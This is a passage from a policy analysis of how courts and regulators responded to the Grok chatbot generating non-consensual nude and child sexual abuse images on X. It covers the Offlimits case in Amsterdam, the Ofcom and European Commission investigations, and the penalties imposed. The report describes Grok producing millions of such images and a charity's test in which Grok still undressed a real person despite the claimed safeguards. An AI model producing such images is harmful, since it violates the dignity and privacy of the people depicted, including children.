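| 3 December | 339 | European Commission | Case still undecided |

Grok had produced the estimated 3 million images by the end of 8 January, before any country blocked it and before Ofcom or the Commission opened a case. Neither an agency fine nor a court penalty could have come in time to prevent them, though a company that expected a large enough fine might have tested the feature before launching it.

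### A charity goes to court

Offlimits, a Dutch charity that fights online sexual abuse, sued because it concluded that regulators were moving too slowly, according to Jahangir (2026) in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*. Dutch law already prohibited making and sharing fake nude images of people without their consent.

The charity Offlimits wrote to the companies on 4 February, demanding that they stop, and got no reply. On 19 February it asked for an urgent hearing. Offlimits' *Summons in Summary Proceedings* (2026) records that the judge agreed the same day to shorten the usual notice period and gave the charity until 24 February to serve the companies. The companies' lawyers first responded on 6 March, "categorically" rejecting any suggestion that Grok could still make such images. The judge heard both sides on 12 March and ruled two weeks later.

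Offlimits wrote its letter 37 days after the launch and went to court 15 days later. The court took only 35 of the 87 days between the launch and the order.

#### Who is responsible for the images

Undressing a real person in a picture uses that person's data without consent, so Offlimits relied on the GDPR, which lets people sue in the country where they live. A picture of an invented child may not involve anyone's data, so the charity relied on the general Dutch law of civil wrongs for those images.

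The companies argued that users make the images and that Grok is only a tool. An Irish minister had made a similar argument in January. The judge replied that X.AI, the xAI company in the case, controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it shares liability for them with its users.

That reasoning partly explains why the court acted quickly. A privacy regulator can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach, as the dispute over Amazon's fine in Luxembourg showed. The Amsterdam judge was only deciding whether to stop the conduct, so he could leave liability undecided.

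#### Did the safeguards work?

Both companies said they wanted to prevent these images, so the hearing was mostly about whether their safeguards worked. On 9 March, three days after the lawyers' denial, Offlimits still got Grok to turn a photograph of a real person into a video of him undressing, without any check that he had agreed.

The companies said they had repeated the charity's prompts and that the version of Grok built into X had refused them. This is limited evidence, because chatbots' answers vary from run to run and the charity may have used the separate Grok app or website. The companies had not tested any prompts that mentioned a child's age, because doing so is illegal. They therefore had little basis for claiming that it was impossible to generate images of child abuse. They also argued in the same case that nobody could guarantee complete success, which further weakened that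 claim.

The hearing had its own weaknesses. The companies had asked Offlimits for the exact prompts, accounts and dates behind its tests, but the charity sent them examples only the day before they appeared in court. A few successful prompts also do not show how often Grok failed. The judge did not need a failure rate, though, because he was asking whether there was reasonable doubt that the safeguards worked.

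#### What the judge ordered

The judge prohibited X.AI from generating images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their consent, and from producing or distributing child sexual abuse images there. The companies that run X may not offer Grok on the platform while it breaks these rules, although the ban on the American company X Corp covers only the undressing of real people. Each of the three companies owes €100,000 for every day it disobeys, up to €10 million, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026). The penalties go to Offlimits, which gives the charity a reason to keep testing Grok. The companies also had to pay €2,226.57 towards the charity's legal costs, presumably a small part of the real bill.

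The ban depends on where the victim lives, not where the user is. Grok does not check where the people in its pictures live, so Offlimits (2026) argues that the companies must switch the function off everywhere. That seems right in practice, although the judge did not order a worldwide ban and X.AI could try to screen out Dutch residents instead.

It is unclear whether the companies obeyed the order. X.AI had to confirm in writing how it had complied, but only to Offlimits. Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam District Court issued ruling in Stichting Offlimits v X* (2026) lists the order as in force and records no later step, and no appeal or penalty payment seems to have become public. Dutch law allows four weeks to appeal against an urgent ruling, but because the order took effect immediately, an appeal would not automatically suspend it.

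### Two agencies still investigating

Ofcom initially acted faster than the charity. It contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened an investigation on 12 January. It sent legally binding requests for information the following week. In February and March it planned to test X and Grok with its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, its formal accusation. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator had found a separate problem: accounts not verified as adult could sometimes open pornography on X. X fixed this immediately. Ofcom then set aside the duties to protect children from harmful content, without making a finding on them, and concentrated on illegal content.

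Even if Ofcom sent its accusation on the last day of 2026, its ordinary timetable would put the hearing in mid-February 2027 at the earliest, 13 months after it opened the case. Ofcom (2026) defended the pace in February 2026, arguing that a fair process makes decisions "stick". It added that the law sets a high bar for asking a court to block a site, and that blocking X could affect freedom of expression.

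Ofcom's powers also had a gap that a faster procedure would not have closed. The Online Safety Act covers images that people share with each other on X, but mostly not images that a chatbot makes for one user. Ofcom could therefore investigate how the images spread on X, but not how the separate Grok app created illegal ones. The gap matters because the app reportedly kept making such images after X restricted its own version of Grok, according to Engadget's *The mother of one of Elon Musk's children is suing xAI*.

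Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation into X and xAI in February. By July, a member of Parliament, Jess Asato, was asking the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). As a private claimant, Asato was taking much the same route as Offlimits.

#### The Commission's case

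The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act. The two main questions are whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether it sent the Commission a special risk report before doing so (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The question about the report should be much easier to answer, since X either sent one or did not. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok, and that one rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle, who studied the legal and technical links between X and Grok, concludes that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it even if X argues that Grok is a separate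 service.

The Commission could rule on the missing report first and leave the harder question for later, as it did with X's blue ticks and advertising. If the Grok case also took two years, a fine would come in January 2028.

#### Why national regulators step back

The Digital Services Act gives the Commission sole power to enforce the duties on systemic risk, which apply only to the largest platforms. National regulators can enforce the Act's other duties against these platforms, but they cannot act on a suspected breach once the Commission opens a case on it. The national regulator for X is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, because X has its European headquarters in Dublin. The regulator said in January that it was working through the Commission.

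The rule is sensible because without it, X might face two fines for one breach or have to follow two conflicting orders. But when the Commission is slow, it also holds up everyone else who could enforce the Act. Something similar happened when Italy's competition authority closed its WhatsApp case after the Commission took over.

The rule covers only regulators acting under that Act, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission could still open a privacy investigation in February. The Amsterdam judge could also rule, because Offlimits relied on privacy law and the law of civil wrongs. If the European Commission had been the only body allowed to act against Grok under any law, there would probably have been no binding order by December.

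### What changed Grok

The companies changed the product in several steps. Their lawyers told the Amsterdam court that on 4 January xAI had strengthened its filters against sexualised images of children. X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January and announced limits on undressing real people on 14 January. The lawyers said such limits applied worldwide by 20 January.

The Commission opened its case six days after the last step, and the Amsterdam order came nine weeks after that step, so neither can have directly caused the January changes. The Asian blocks came after the first two steps but may have influenced the announcement of 14 January. Ofcom's new investigation may also have influenced it, as may Malaysia's announcement on 13 January that it would take legal action against X and xAI.

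Publicity is at least as plausible a cause. Reuters reported on 3 January that Grok was producing a flood of nearly nude images of real people, and xAI strengthened its child safety filters the next day. On 9 January three American senators asked Apple and Google to enforce their app store rules. X and xAI could have lost many more users by being removed from those stores than by being blocked in Indonesia. The companies also had reason to act because many advertisers would not want to appear beside such pictures.

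My Mobile India's *xAI Says Grok Will Stop Objectionable Editing on Images as Calls Grow* reports that some of the restrictions applied only in certain jurisdictions. This does suggest that the law mattered, because the criticism came from all over the world, and a company worried only about its reputation would have little reason to vary the restrictions by location.

The main changes reached almost every country at about the same time, including countries whose regulators had done nothing, so there is no comparison group for judging the effect of regulators' actions. The documents that the Commission ordered X to keep may show what its managers were worried about on 13 January. Until someone publishes them, nobody outside the companies can say how much each kind of pressure contributed.

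The January changes were also incomplete. On 16 January the Guardian reported that its journalists could still make videos of real women stripping to bikinis and post them on X, and the Offlimits test worked almost two months later. The Dutch order may have closed the remaining gaps, but no published test dates from after 26 March. Ofcom scheduled its own tests for the weeks just before the order. If it repeated them now and Grok refused far more often, the order would be one plausible reason.

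The clearest case of a regulator changing the product concerned age checks, not undressing. Ofcom told X about the gap in its checks, and X closed it without a fine, an order or a finding. This is Ofcom's own account, but the fix was specific and followed directly from the complaint. The fix also required little of X, so it is weak evidence that a private warning would persuade a company to give up a popular feature.

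### Comparing the routes

The blocks were fastest, at 12 and 13 days. The court order took 87 days, and neither Ofcom nor the Commission had reached even a first decision after nine or ten months. Offlimits used an emergency procedure, while the two agencies were running full investigations that could end in a fine, so this gap doesn't show that courts are faster than agencies. A fairer comparison is with Italy's privacy regulator, whose emergency orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek came within days.

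An agency might have done the same here. X.AI's European privacy policy names the American company as responsible for Dutch people's data. If X.AI had no main base in the EU, any national privacy regulator could have restricted it, as Italy's restricted OpenAI before OpenAI had an Irish base. The Digital Services Act also lets the Commission order interim measures when users face serious harm. The Commission had threatened to use that power against TikTok Lite, but it opened an ordinary investigation into X.

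#### Accuracy and lawful users

The responses differed widely in how much they burdened people who had done nothing wrong. Nobody needs a tool that undresses strangers without their consent, so fairly weak evidence can justify an order against that function alone. Suppose that each month the function does €10 million of harm and a stricter filter would also block lawful pictures worth €500,000. Under the threshold rule for interim measures, the regulator should act if it thinks the conduct is more than about 5% likely to be unlawful.

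Blocking all of Grok also removes every lawful use. If those uses are worth €10 million a month, the threshold rises to 50%. It rises further if the block prevents only part of the harm. That was probably true of the Asian blocks, which covered the chatbot but not X itself, so a person abroad could still digitally undress an Indonesian woman and post the result where her neighbours could see it. If half of the harm came from abroad, the threshold would be about 67%. In January, when anyone could see the images on X, a regulator could reasonably have been more than 67% sure. Malaysia also promised to lift its restriction once effective safeguards were in place, which limited the loss to lawful users.

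Another problem with the Dutch order is that it sets no acceptable failure rate, while the companies say they cannot guarantee complete success. If they are right, the only safe way to comply may be to stop Grok from editing any pictures of people, even to change the background of a holiday photograph. The penalties would then punish a company with a good filter as heavily as one with no filter. A better order might specify a test and an acceptable failure rate. A judge could hardly design such a test in two weeks, but Ofcom's engineers probably could.

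#### Deterrence

X launched image editing with Grok 24 days after the Commission fined it €120 million. The fine was for different breaches, and the company may have finished most of the work on the feature by then, but a fine under the same law clearly did not make X cautious enough. Vergnolle cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and that the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

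The Dutch penalties are large enough to matter at first. Together the three companies would owe €300,000 a day. If a subscription costs €8 a month, that equals the fees of about 1.1 million subscribers, and it is very unlikely that the undressing function alone brought in that many. But the penalties stop after 100 days. A company that ignored the order from the start would have reached that limit in early July, and Offlimits would then have had to return to court. The Commission can charge a company that disobeys its orders up to 5% of average daily turnover, with no such limit. For a company with an annual turnover of €3 billion, that would be about €410,000 a day. But the Commission cannot charge X anything over Grok until it has made a decision that X can disobey.

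Losing a market seems to worry the companies more. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) quotes a filing in which SpaceX warned investors that such inquiries could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". Lawyers list almost every possible risk in these filings, so the warning is only modest evidence of what managers fear.

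Private lawsuits may turn out to be the larger expense. The city of Baltimore and three teenagers in Tennessee filed separate suits in March. In August SpaceX said it had set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*). That sum covers all its cases, including patent disputes, so the share due to Grok's images could be small.

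#### Durability

The Dutch order is binding but provisional, and a court hearing the full case could decide differently. The order should be easiest to enforce against X's Irish company, because courts across the EU recognise each other's judgments. Offlimits would first need a Dutch court to determine the total owed. Collecting from the two American companies would be harder, for the same reason that European regulators have struggled to collect from Clearview.

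Ofcom and the Commission are presumably taking so long partly to make their decisions harder to overturn. Neither has yet issued a decision that could be overturned, so we cannot tell from this scandal whether the extra months were worth it.

American states chose different tools. California's letter demanded that xAI stop, but the attorney general would have to sue to enforce it. Minnesota passed the first US law against nudification apps, and xAI challenged it in federal court. The company argued that the ban was too broad and that less restrictive rules could achieve the same goals. According to Engadget's *xAI is challenging a new Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps*, xAI also told the court that it forbids nudified images and had sued users who got around its filters.

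The company asked for an emergency order on 29 July, three days before the law took effect and almost three months after its signing. The judge refused, partly because the long delay suggested that the harm to xAI was not immediate (Сизов, *Суддя відхиляє прохання xAI заблокувати заборону Міннесоти на додатки для «оголення»*, 2026). The ban was still in force in September while the case continued (Drimble, *Rechter VS handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden ondanks verzet Musk*, 2026).
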